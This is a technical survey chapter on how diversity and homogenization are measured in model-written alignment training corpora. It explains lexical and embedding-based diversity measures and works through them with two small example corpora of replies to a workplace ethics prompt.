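# Measuring diversity and homogenization in synthetic alignment corpora

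## What diversity means in a corpus written by several models

A synthetic alignment corpus is text that language models write and developers use to train another model to behave as they or its users want. Some of the text is dialogue in which an assistant answers people the way the developers would like. Some consists of documents, such as invented articles that describe how a model acts and on what principles. The rest is preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Human annotators can produce all of this, but they are expensive, and models now write much of it.

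In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), a statement of the values it wants its Claude models to hold, Anthropic explains that Claude writes documents about the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, replies that fit it, and rankings of possible replies. All of these can be used to train later Claude models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on similar synthetic documents, about a Model Spec (a written account of how the model should behave), before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which Spec the documents discussed.

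If a corpus can change a model's values, it matters how wide a range of values the corpus contains. Developers often try to widen that range by having several models write the text, which produces a mixed-source corpus. Whether this works depends on what "range" means, since the word can refer to several properties, and a corpus can have one without the others.

### Prompt writer, generator and judge

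Three roles shape the corpus. The prompt writer, a person or a model, chooses the questions. The generator is the model that writes the replies or documents. The judge, usually another model, scores, ranks or filters the output. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the common routine for preference data: a pool of models writes several candidate replies to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the developer keeps one as "chosen" and one as "rejected". Training then makes replies like the chosen one more likely and replies like the rejected one less likely. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four models at random from a pool of 17 for each of about 64,000 prompts and had GPT-4 score the replies. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a pool of 30 models from 12 families.

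Each role can narrow the corpus by itself. If the prompt writer asks only for recipes and travel tips, no choice of generators will bring out disagreement about questions like "What should a manager do about an employee who padded an expense claim by 40 dollars?" If the prompts do include that question and four generators recommend four different things, but the judge always prefers the same recommendation, then training rewards a single answer. The number of generators is the easiest figure to report, but it doesn't show whether the prompts allow for disagreement or whether the judge always favors one answer.

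Whoever writes the specification for a document corpus does much of the narrowing, often on purpose. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, start from a short description of a fact, rule or motivation and generate a corpus from it that spans document types, domains and intended audiences. In one setting, a corpus describes trading-ship dispatchers who follow a charter, and a rival corpus describes dispatchers who maximize profit. Each corpus keeps the motivation fixed, which is a good design for teaching one rule, but "diverse" then describes only the document types, domains and audiences.

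### Why developers mix generators

Cui and colleagues used several models partly to avoid candidate replies that were all alike.

The other reason has to do with style. If the chosen replies all come from one model and the rejected replies all come from another, any stylistic difference between the two models predicts the label, regardless of the replies' quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this effect. If one model uses bullet points in a share p of its replies and the other in a share q, a classifier that looks only at bullet points picks out the chosen reply with probability 1/2 + |p − q|/2. With p at 80 percent and q at 30 percent, this is 75 percent, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not lower it. The model in training can then learn to use bullet points instead of learning to write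 better replies. A larger pool of models helps because the model that uses many bullet points will sometimes have written the rejected reply, so the gap partly averages out. Some of it remains if, for instance, the stronger models in the pool also tend to write longer answers.

Ten models with different formatting habits but the same opinions would satisfy the style argument. A developer can also close the stylistic gap without mixing generators, by having one model write both sides of each pair. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with several mixtures. The mixtures did about as well on general benchmarks, but models given safety training on them were easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on pairs they had written themselves. Anyone who mixes generators to get varied values is therefore assuming that different models do supply different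 values.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Testing that assumption requires a definition of diversity, and the field has been careless about defining it. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, reviewed five years of papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title and counted roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, complain that researchers call datasets diverse without saying in what respect.

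Both groups use a scheme from science policy. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, treats diversity as a property of any system whose elements can be sorted into categories. In ecology, the elements are animals or plants and the categories are species. In a corpus, the elements might be replies and the categories the recommendations they make. Stirling then distinguishes three properties.

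Variety is the number of categories. A community of 20 species has more variety than a community of 10. Suppose a set of replies about the expense claim includes dismissal, a warning and forgiveness. Its variety is three, and a reply proposing a fine would make it four.

Balance is how evenly the elements fill the categories. Three species with 100 animals each are better balanced than three species with 150, 100 and 50. If 90 replies out of 100 recommend a warning, five dismissal and five forgiveness, variety is still three but the balance is poor. Some developers control the balance among generators. For example, *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), which presents a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, rotates six models and lets none of them write more than 30 percent of the documents. This evens out authorship but doesn't limit the share of documents with the same content.

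Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Five bird species and five insect species are more disparate than ten insect species. Dismissal, a warning and forgiveness are much more disparate than a private warning, a written warning and a final warning, though each set has three categories.

Stirling argues that diversity needs variety, balance and disparity, and that none is enough alone. Twenty kinds of beetle are less diverse than a somewhat smaller set of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that takes 90 percent from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than one split equally among three more similar sources. Somebody also has to draw the categories, a difficulty that matters a lot for text. "Renewable energy" can be one category or several, such as wind, solar, hydro and tidal. "Warn the employee"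 can be one recommendation or half a dozen, depending on whether differences in privacy, formality and severity count. Whoever sets the boundaries makes a judgment about disparity, and the variety figure depends on that judgment.

Stirling doubts that any single index could combine variety, balance and disparity in a uniquely sound way. In practice, researchers in language processing mostly count categories or compute average distances, and Estève and colleagues found hardly any pure measures of balance. Su and colleagues have since built a benchmark that tests measures on each of the three properties separately.

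### Diversity within and between generators

So far we have treated the corpus as a single set of replies. In a mixed-source corpus, we also know which model wrote each reply, so we can borrow ecologists' terms for diversity within and between sites, treating each model as a site. Alpha diversity is the diversity within each site, averaged over sites. Gamma diversity is the diversity of all the sites pooled. Beta diversity is how much the sites differ from one another.

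Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, explain the split into alpha, beta and gamma diversity to machine-learning readers with two forests, each with the same 50 species of tree. Every plot in the mixed forest contains all 50 species, while every plot in the patchwork forest contains only one, which changes from plot to plot. Both forests have a gamma of 50 when their plots are pooled, but alpha is 50 in the mixed forest and 1 in the patchwork forest. Beta was originally defined as gamma divided by alpha, so it is 1 for the mixed forest and 50 for the patchwork forest. An ecology paper, *Community assembly*, interprets this ratio as the effective number of distinct communities in the region. Some ecologists subtract alpha from gamma instead of dividing, so readers need to know which version was used to interpret a reported beta.

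The same measures apply with generators in place of plots. If 17 models contribute equally and beta is 1, the pool is no different in the chosen categories from one model writing 17 times as much. If beta is 17, no two models share a category. Developers mix models in the hope of a high beta. A corpus can also have a fairly high gamma with a low beta because each generator is varied by itself, and in that case a developer could have used just one of them.

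Pooling several models' output can leave a corpus less diverse than its most diverse source. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) reports the Shannon entropy of grammatical constructions, which rises with both variety and balance. Human-written news scored 3.342, the highest-scoring single model 3.284, and all the models' output pooled together 3.265. The pool gained a few rare constructions that only one model used, but it also added more of the common constructions that every model used, and the loss of balance outweighed the gain in variety.

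### Homogenization needs a reference

Homogenization is a narrowing of variation relative to some reference, so a claim of homogenization is meaningless unless it states the reference. The reference might be people's answers to the same prompts, an earlier version of the corpus, or the output of a single generator, and the same corpus can be narrow compared with one and wide compared with another. Suppose 95 percent of the replies about the expense claim recommend a private warning. If 95 percent of working managers would do the same, the corpus is no narrower than the managers' answers, but it is much narrower than the answers of a group of ethicists who split evenly among four options.

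Schaeffer and colleagues question the evidence of Jiang and colleagues (2025), who argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind" with strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of replies with that of pairs of replies to unrelated prompts, a baseline that makes any writer who stays on topic, human or machine, look repetitive. Their best-known example was that models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compare it to a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have lost variety or may be faithfully copying human habit. Only human answers to the same prompt could distinguish these explanations, and such answers are getting hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid crowd workers but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that models had written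 most of the submissions.

Even with a fixed human reference, whether models appear more or less diverse than people depends on the feature measured. In the comparison of news texts, the models' grammar was less varied than people's, but most of the models used a more varied vocabulary.

Choosing a reference also partly means deciding what the corpus is for. Stirling points out that deliberately diversifying means including options one otherwise rates lower. A developer who gives dismissal and forgiveness equal shares in the corpus will train on some replies they think are wrong, which may or may not be justified.

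### Wording, ideas and values

The remaining question is what the categories are categories of. In model-written text at least three things can vary.

Wording covers vocabulary, sentence shape, length and formatting. Ideas are the content of a reply, such as the comparison it draws, the reason it gives or the step it suggests. A metaphor that makes time a river and one that makes it a thief differ in idea, but the difference has no moral weight. Values are what a reply treats as important, and a verdict is what it recommends in a particular case. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. One reply offers the support of the user's faith, and another says that healing takes time. If every candidate reply is secular, an annotator who would prefer the religious one cannot express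 that preference, however differently the candidates are worded.

Replies can vary in wording, ideas, verdicts or values without varying in all four. Two replies can both recommend a warning for the padded claim, one because a first offence deserves a second chance and the other because the company might lose an appeal against dismissal. They share a verdict but differ in their ideas, and probably in their values too. Conversely, the idea that 40 dollars is a small sum can support either a warning or outright forgiveness. Verdicts are the easiest part to identify in a text, but they are an imperfect guide to the values behind them. More varied wording doesn't necessarily mean more varied values either. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is) of 21 models, the range of values in the replies did not steadily widen, and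 the models still shared much the same default values.

Two miniature corpora make the distinction concrete. Each holds four replies to the expense-claim prompt.

| Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|
| Give her a quiet verbal warning | The manager should dismiss the employee |
| Caution the employee in private today | The manager should warn the employee |
| A discreet reprimand would be enough | The manager should forgive the employee |
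| Speak sternly with this person alone | The manager should fine the employee |

Corpus A has one verdict worded four ways. Corpus B has four verdicts written from one template, with a single word changed each time. The pair is useful for testing diversity measures, because a measure of differences in judgment should score Corpus B well above Corpus A. Later sections score both. Real corpora are never this clear-cut, and the pair is not evidence of how often either pattern occurs.

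## Counting words and phrases

Counting words and phrases is the easiest way to measure a corpus's diversity, because it requires no human survey and no second model. The more a corpus repeats the same words or phrases, the less diverse it is by these measures. A token is one occurrence of a word, and a type is a distinct word. "The manager should dismiss the employee" has six tokens but five types, because "the" occurs twice. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a run of two is a bigram.

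### Five measures of repetition

The type-token ratio is the number of types divided by the number of tokens, V/L. Corpus A has 24 tokens and 23 types, since only "a" occurs twice, so its ratio is 0.96. Corpus B also has 24 tokens but only 8 types, so its ratio is 0.33.

Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of n-grams, which applies the same ratio to phrases. Every reply in the two corpora has six words and therefore five bigrams, so each corpus of four replies has 20. In Corpus A no bigram occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 20/20, or 1.00. In Corpus B, "the manager", "manager should" and "the employee" occur in all four replies and count once each. Each reply adds only two bigrams of its own, such as "should dismiss" and "dismiss the". That gives 3 + 8 = 11 distinct bigrams out of 20, or 0.55. Corpus A scores almost twice as high as Corpus B, even though its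 replies all give the same verdict and those in Corpus B give four different ones.

Published versions of distinct-n differ slightly. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) counts n-grams inside each text and then pools them, as above. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) first joins all the texts into one string. This creates extra bigrams where one text meets the next and changes Corpus B's score to 12/23, or 0.52.

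N-gram entropy also accounts for balance. It is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th distinct n-gram's share of all n-grams. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez, 2024) illustrates how entropy differs from type-token ratio with ten-word texts in a two-word language. A text that uses each word five times has the same type-token ratio as a text that uses one of them nine times, but about twice the entropy. Bigram entropy is 4.32 bits for Corpus A and 3.12 bits for Corpus B. Raising 2 to these powers gives the effective number of bigrams, which is the number of equally common bigrams that would have the same entropy. It is 20 for Corpus A and 8.7 for Corpus B.

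Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures the share of a translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference translation. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the corpus as the reference. *PBBQ* (2025), which presents a Persian bias benchmark, describes it as computing BLEU for each text against the others and averaging the results. A high Self-BLEU therefore means low diversity. With n-grams of up to three words, BLEU is the cube root of p₁ × p₂ × p₃, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of matching words, bigrams and trigrams (with a penalty for texts that are too short). For each reply in Corpus B these shares are 5/6, 3/5 and 1/4, which gives a score of 0.5. Corpus A scores 0 because its replies have no bigram in common.

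| Measure | Corpus A (one verdict) | Corpus B (four verdicts) | More diverse when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.96 | 0.33 | higher |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | higher |
| Bigram entropy (bits) | 4.32 | 3.12 | higher |
| Self-BLEU, up to trigrams | 0 | 0.50 | lower |

The fifth measure, the compression ratio, is the size of a text file divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Compression replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier occurrences, so repetitive text has a higher ratio. *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data* (Chaudhary, 2025) reports a ratio of 16.3 for a file with "Call an Uber" once and "Play the music" a hundred times, whereas ordinary prose usually has a ratio between 2 and 3. Corpora A and B are too short for this measure because gzip adds a fixed overhead to every file.

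Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, compared these measures on news summaries by six models. The compression ratio is fast to compute and correlated strongly with most of the n-gram scores. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with the others, but it is slow because it compares every text with every other. They estimated that such pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

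### Size changes the score

All of these scores except perhaps Self-BLEU depend heavily on the length of the text. As a text gets longer, new words appear less often because the common ones have already appeared. Heaps' law describes this as V = αLᵝ, where V is the number of distinct words, L is the total number of words, and β is between 0 and 1. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues measured β between 0.53 and 0.61 in six collections of English, Spanish and Turkish text, each with more than a billion words. The type-token ratio, V/L, is therefore αLᵝ⁻¹, which falls as L grows. If β is 0.55, a corpus ten times as long as another has about 35 percent of the shorter one's type-token ratio, even if the same people wrote both in the same way.

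Comparing type-token ratios can be misleading when the texts differ greatly in length. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) reports a ratio of 0.074 for a ChatGPT-generated memoir of about 31,000 words and 0.015 for a collection of eight million words by human writers. This difference doesn't mean that ChatGPT's vocabulary is five times as rich.

Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, drew artificial texts at random from a fixed distribution of words, so that only length varied, and the score dropped sharply with length. Measured entropy rises with sample size, because a larger sample catches more rare words. If one generator produces two corpora, the larger will therefore tend to look less diverse by type-token ratio and more diverse by entropy.

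Length can also reverse a diversity ranking of real training data. Shaib and colleagues measured the compression ratios of several instruction datasets. Dolly, which people wrote, scored 2.58 and Open Assistant 2.89, so Dolly looked more diverse. With length controlled, Dolly scored 2.83 and Open Assistant 2.37. The model-written Unnatural Instructions ranked least diverse both times.

### Scoring equal-sized samples

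One remedy is a moving average. The program computes the type-token ratio of words 1 to 100, then of words 2 to 101, and so on to the end, and averages the results. Notes from Covington Innovations, the site of one of the method's two inventors, call the plain ratio "a badly conceived statistic" and recommend the moving average because it depends on the window size and not on the length of the text. In a corpus, however, it detects only repetition within a window. If every reply runs to 300 words and opens with the same sentence, no 100-word window contains that sentence twice, so the repetition doesn't lower the score.

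Rarefaction avoids this. Ecologists developed it because larger samples contain more species. They warn against dividing the number of species by the number of individuals, as the type-token ratio does with different words and total words. Instead, they draw random subsamples of the same size from each community, count the species in each subsample and average the counts. To compare generators, a developer can draw, say, 500 replies from each, cut them to the same length, compute the score, and repeat the draw many times. *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (2025) points out that linguistics has had a length-insensitive index since the 1960s, which estimates how many different words each text would contain at a common length.

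Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, shows how much sample size can affect word entropy. The data were samples of posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. In May, when the samples varied in size, word entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of posts in the sample. Average entropy was 0.035 bits lower in May than in April, but 0.050 bits higher when six small May samples were left out. Kopteva then drew 703 word occurrences at random from each sample's 200 most frequent words, 50 times over, and averaged the entropies. By this measure, entropy fell by 0.160 bits with the small samples and by 0.172 without them. Some dependence on sample size remained, and it changed with the number of words drawn, so a rarefied score should be reported with that number.

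Liu and colleagues instead correct the denominator, dividing the number of distinct words N by the number expected in a text of C words if all V vocabulary words were equally likely, which is V[1 − ((V−1)/V)ᶜ]. They asked crowd workers to rate the diversity of replies from ten dialogue systems. The rank correlation with these ratings rose from 0.42 for the original score to 0.62 for the corrected one on one dataset, and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. Real words are far from equally likely, though, and the corrected score still fell with length on Twitter data.

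Even when the corpora are the same size, model-written text usually looks less varied than human-written text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, found only two studies in which models scored higher than people on lexical diversity. The comparison of news texts in the previous section is another exception, since most models there had a richer vocabulary than people. Massaro compared eight million words written by people with a mixed-source corpus of eight million words written by various models. The people used 122,758 different words and the models used 46,260. Distinct-4 was 0.89 for the people and 0.69 for the models.

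The gap between human and model text depends on the amount of text measured. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that model text compresses more than human text of similar length, and that it becomes more compressible in longer documents while human text does not. In *Human--LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026), the Heaps exponent β is 0.539 for human answers and 0.522 for GPT-3.5 answers. If the Heaps coefficient α were the same for both, the human vocabulary would be about 17 percent larger at 10,000 words and about 26 percent larger at a million.

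### Do personas make synthetic data more varied?

Some developers try to get varied text from one generator by giving it personas, short descriptions of the person it should write as. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether this works. They used the compression ratios of the text and of its parts of speech, the sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4, a count of four-word phrases that recur across texts, and BERTScore, which compares texts by matching words by meaning as well as spelling.

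Two synthetic prompt sets, in which a model invented requests that various personas might make, scored worse on all five measures than two sets written by people. The synthetic sets had compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, compared with 2.58 and 2.47 for the human-written sets. The comparison includes no reported adjustment for prompt length, and differences in length could explain part of the gap.

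Kambhatla and colleagues next looked at replies, using 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly and 100 detailed personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of model-written personas. They made a coarse version of each persona by keeping only its first clause, so "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". Models then answered the prompts with no persona, a coarse one or a detailed one. In half the conditions, the prompt set a word limit based on the length of the human reply to the same prompt. To score a persona condition, they gave each of the 100 prompts a different persona, scored the 100 replies together, and averaged the scores over 100 random pairings of prompts and personas (three for BERTScore, which is slow).

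| Compression ratio of replies (lower is more diverse) | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Coarse persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Coarse persona, word limit | 2.51 | 2.24 |
| Detailed persona, word limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |

The human replies scored 2.51. Personas helped a little, but adding detail to them hardly mattered, and for Llama a word limit alone helped more than any persona. In the published version, Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that fine-grained detail adds minimal diversity compared with a length limit, which they credit with reducing repetition. Shorter texts score better on this measure anyway, so part of the improvement is probably the length effect again. Personas also made Llama repeat more four-word phrases across replies and made DeepSeek's replies more uniform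 in length.

The sample replies suggest that the scores miss repeated content. When Kambhatla and colleagues asked for the best day trips near San Francisco, Llama recommended Palm Springs, hundreds of miles away in southern California, with no persona, the coarse one and the detailed one. The wording changed each time, from a plain description to a PR manager's enthusiasm about photo opportunities. This is the pattern of Corpus A in real output, though three replies to one prompt can't show how common it is. Kambhatla and colleagues leave the diversity of content to future work.

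### Checking the measures against ratings

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked which measures pick out the more diverse of two sets of sentences. In their main task, a model receives a few concepts, such as walk, dog, take, park and couple, and writes four sensible sentences that use all of them. Seven of the 12 measures they tested were form-based measures, which count shared or repeated n-grams. The other five were content-based measures, which compare embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

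Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which set in each pair was more diverse, because human ratings at that scale are expensive. When they asked it directly, it chose the second set in 87 percent of pairs, even though they had shuffled the order. They therefore had it rate each set from 1 to 5, five times, and took the set with the higher average as the more diverse. In the prompt, the researchers instructed it not to count nonsense as diversity and included eight examples on which human annotators had agreed. They discarded pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point. As a check, five trained annotators judged 70 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o 80.6 percent of the time, though they agreed only moderately with one another.

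The sentence sets also varied in quality by design. Some were fluent, with paraphrases replacing up to half of the sentences to reduce diversity. Others contained nonsense that a model wrote deliberately, or sentences in which a program had shuffled the nouns or all the words. On the sentences from GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o's ratings in 48 percent of pairs, which is no better than chance. Distinct-4 agreed in 64 percent, and the best embedding measure in 81 percent.

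Most of Self-BLEU's failure came from the broken text. Shuffling the words of a sentence destroys nearly all the phrases it shares with other sentences, so Self-BLEU scores the result as highly diverse. It agreed with the ratings in only 28 percent of the broken pairs. In the fluent pairs it agreed in 74 percent, compared with 80 percent for the best embedding measure. On a second task, explaining why a statement makes no sense, Self-BLEU and the best embedding measure both reached 77 percent.

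Alignment corpora contain few shuffled sentences, so the fluent pairs are the better guide here, and embeddings do modestly better on them. The ratings don't show much beyond that. GPT-4o matched the human annotators about 81 percent of the time, so we can't tell from its ratings whether a measure that matches it 80 percent of the time is better than one that matches it 77 percent of the time. The raters were also looking for different scenes and perspectives on a topic, which are differences in ideas, and none of the tasks required a moral judgment.

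### What word counts can find

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one because a developer can look up the repeated strings that produced it. In the memoir by ChatGPT, Massaro found "as an AI" 110 times and "despite these challenges" 16 times. In a similar length of Henry Adams's autobiography, the most common three-word phrase is "he could not", which occurs 22 times. In the larger collections, the models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and the human writers 870 times. In preference data, such stock phrases can reveal which reply was chosen, as bullet points can.

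Word counts also find near-duplicates, and they can find templates if every word is replaced with its part of speech before the text is compressed. "The manager should dismiss the employee" and "A parent could scold the child" then become the same sequence, although they share only the word "the". Of the scores Shaib and colleagues tried on one set of news summaries, this part-of-speech score most often separated the models' writing from people's.

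A high score shows only that the strings differ. Massaro assumes, as a rough approximation, that different word sequences make different claims, and infers that people express more ideas than models in the same number of words. Corpus A is a counterexample to the assumption, as is Chaudhary's pair "Play the music" and "Start a song". A middling score also doesn't show what kind of variation produced it. If the four verbs in Corpus B were "dismiss", "fire", "sack" and "discharge", the corpus would contain only one verdict, but its distinct-2 would still be 0.55.

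This matters most when a developer also uses word overlap to filter the corpus. Any two replies in Corpus B share three of their five bigrams. A filter that deletes any reply sharing more than half of its bigrams with an earlier one would keep only the first, "The manager should dismiss the employee", and discard the other three verdicts. It would keep all four replies in Corpus A.

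## Distances between text embeddings

"Play the music" and "Start a song" have similar meanings but no words in common, so the measures in the previous section count them as entirely different. An embedding model maps each text to a point, with similar texts close together, so researchers can measure a corpus's diversity by how its points are arranged. Whether embeddings help with Corpus A and Corpus B depends on which texts the model places close together, and most embedding models place texts mainly by topic.

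### From text to similarity matrix

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers. A typical one splits the text into words and parts of words, computes a list for each part based on its context, and averages these lists into one. MiniLM, a small and popular model, produces 384 numbers, and larger models produce around 4,096. The individual numbers have no plain meaning. During training, developers give the model pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer, and adjust it until the lists for paired texts are closer together than the lists for random pairs.

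The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine distance is one minus this similarity. For example, the two-number embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6 and a distance of 0.4. Texts whose embeddings point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and unrelated texts have a distance near 1.

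Most embedding models accept only a limited length of text and ignore the rest. If a reply discusses the expense claim for several pages and recommends dismissal in the last line, its embedding could therefore leave out the verdict. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that can split a long text into chunks and average their embeddings. This includes the last line, but only as a small part of the average.

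For a corpus of n texts, the pairwise cosine similarities form an n × n matrix K, where Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between texts i and j and every diagonal entry is 1. Most of the measures below reduce this matrix to one number.

### Average distance

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance over all pairs of texts, 2/(n(n−1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ, where dᵢⱼ = 1 − Kᵢⱼ and the sum runs over each pair once.

Rao's quadratic entropy also works with categories of unequal size. It is Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, where pᵢ is the share of category i and dᵢⱼ is the distance between categories i and j. This is the expected distance between two items drawn at random. In the earlier set of replies, 90 percent recommend a warning, 5 percent dismissal and 5 percent forgiveness. If each verdict has a distance of 1 from the others, Q is 0.185, compared with 0.667 for equal shares. If each of n texts is its own category, Q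 is the mean pairwise distance times (n−1)/n.

The average distance between texts becomes less sensitive as a corpus gets more varied. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) illustrates this weakness with simple shapes. Suppose a large corpus consists of m equal groups, with identical texts inside each group and unrelated texts in different groups. The average distance is then about 1 − 1/m, which is 0.90 for 10 groups and 0.98 for 50, so five times as many groups add only 0.08.

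Friedman and Dieng also object that averages don't reflect how features combine. Suppose four replies each give a verdict (warn or dismiss) and a reason (fairness or deterrence), and the distance between two replies is the share of these features on which they differ. In one corpus, two replies warn for fairness and two dismiss for deterrence. In another, each reply has a different combination of verdict and reason. The mean pairwise distance is 0.67 in both.

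### Effective numbers of texts

Friedman and Dieng propose the Vendi Score, which gives the second of these corpora a higher score than the first, 2.83 against 2. To compute it, one divides K by n and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the corpus lies along one of n perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for category shares in the formula for an effective number:

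Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all n texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If all the texts are unrelated, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. The corpus with m groups scores m, so going from 10 groups to 50 multiplies the score by five. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the formula, which has order 1, to other orders. The order sets how much weight rare items get, as in ecologists' measures of species diversity.

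Effective rank comes from signal processing and applies the same formula to any matrix. It is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ and the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, which generalize eigenvalues to matrices that need not be square. The effective rank of K is exactly the Vendi Score. The effective rank of the table of embeddings, with one row per text, is higher because the table's singular values are the square roots of K's eigenvalues and so are more even. A reported effective rank is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the matrix.

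The Vendi Score can also measure the beta diversity of a mixed-source corpus, which is the pool's score divided by the geometric mean of the sources' separate scores. Friedman and Dieng prove that if the sources contribute equally and no text in one resembles any text in another, the pool's score is that mean times the number of sources. If all the sources have the same content, pooling them adds nothing, so beta ranges from 1 to the number of sources. The emb-diversity study reports scores for 1,000 lines each of news (90), scientific abstracts (106), GitHub discussions (141) and YouTube text (193), whose geometric mean is 127. A 1,000-line mixture of all four scored 203, so beta is about 1.6 out of a possible 4. This is probably an underestimate, because each source supplied only part of the mixture and smaller samples tend to score lower. Still, the mixture scored only 5 percent higher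 than YouTube alone. Generators that answer the same prompts will probably overlap much more than news and YouTube do.

### DCScore and Graph Entropy

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, treat diversity as a classification problem. Their DCScore asks how reliably a classifier could tell each text from all the others. The probability of assigning text i to the class of text j is

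P[i, j] = exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Kᵢₖ/τ)

and the DCScore is the sum of P[i, i] over all the texts, that is, the expected number of texts the classifier gets right. The setting τ controls how sharply the classifier distinguishes similar texts. In principle the score runs from 1 to n, but whether it gets near n depends on τ. With cosine similarity and τ = 1, even 10,000 completely unrelated texts score only about 2.7.

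To validate DCScore, Zhu and colleagues had two Llama 2 models write texts at 21 temperatures and assumed that a higher temperature gives more diverse text. DCScore and the Vendi Score both had rank correlations with temperature of about 0.98 or more. However, distinct-n, which uses phrase counts, reached at least 0.97, so the test doesn't show that embeddings detect anything that phrase counts miss. It also doesn't show that the scores track the range of values in the texts, since that range did not steadily widen with temperature in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

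The comparison of DCScore with human judgment is more informative. Three people ranked the datasets by diversity, and the rank correlation with DCScore was between 0.79 and 0.90 depending on the task. It was lower for two of the four tasks, where many texts opened with identical content. The human judges mostly ignored the shared openings and compared what followed, whereas DCScore used embeddings of the whole texts. Corpus B has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its replies differ only in one verb.

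Graph Entropy measures diversity using the distances between texts. Yu, Khadivi and Xu, in *Can Data Diversity Enhance Learning Generalization?*, used it with sentence embeddings to choose varied training samples. The calculation divides each text's distances to all the other texts by their total, takes the entropy of the resulting shares, and sums these entropies over all the texts. Graph Entropy is highest when every text is equally far from all the others. It is lower when texts form clusters, because a text in a cluster is much closer to some texts than to others.

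### Scores for the two example corpora

The table below applies these measures to Corpus A and Corpus B, using assumed rather than measured similarities. All pairs in Corpus A are assigned a cosine similarity of 0.4 because the wording differs, and all pairs in Corpus B are assigned 0.8 because the replies share a template.

| Measure | Corpus A (one verdict), assumed cosine 0.4 | Corpus B (four verdicts), assumed cosine 0.8 |
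|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy (each text its own category) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Vendi Score | 3.26 | 1.80 |
| Effective rank of the embedding table | 3.82 | 3.14 |
| DCScore, τ = 1 | 1.51 | 1.16 |
| DCScore, τ = 0.1 | 3.97 | 2.84 |
| Graph Entropy | 4.39 | 4.39 |

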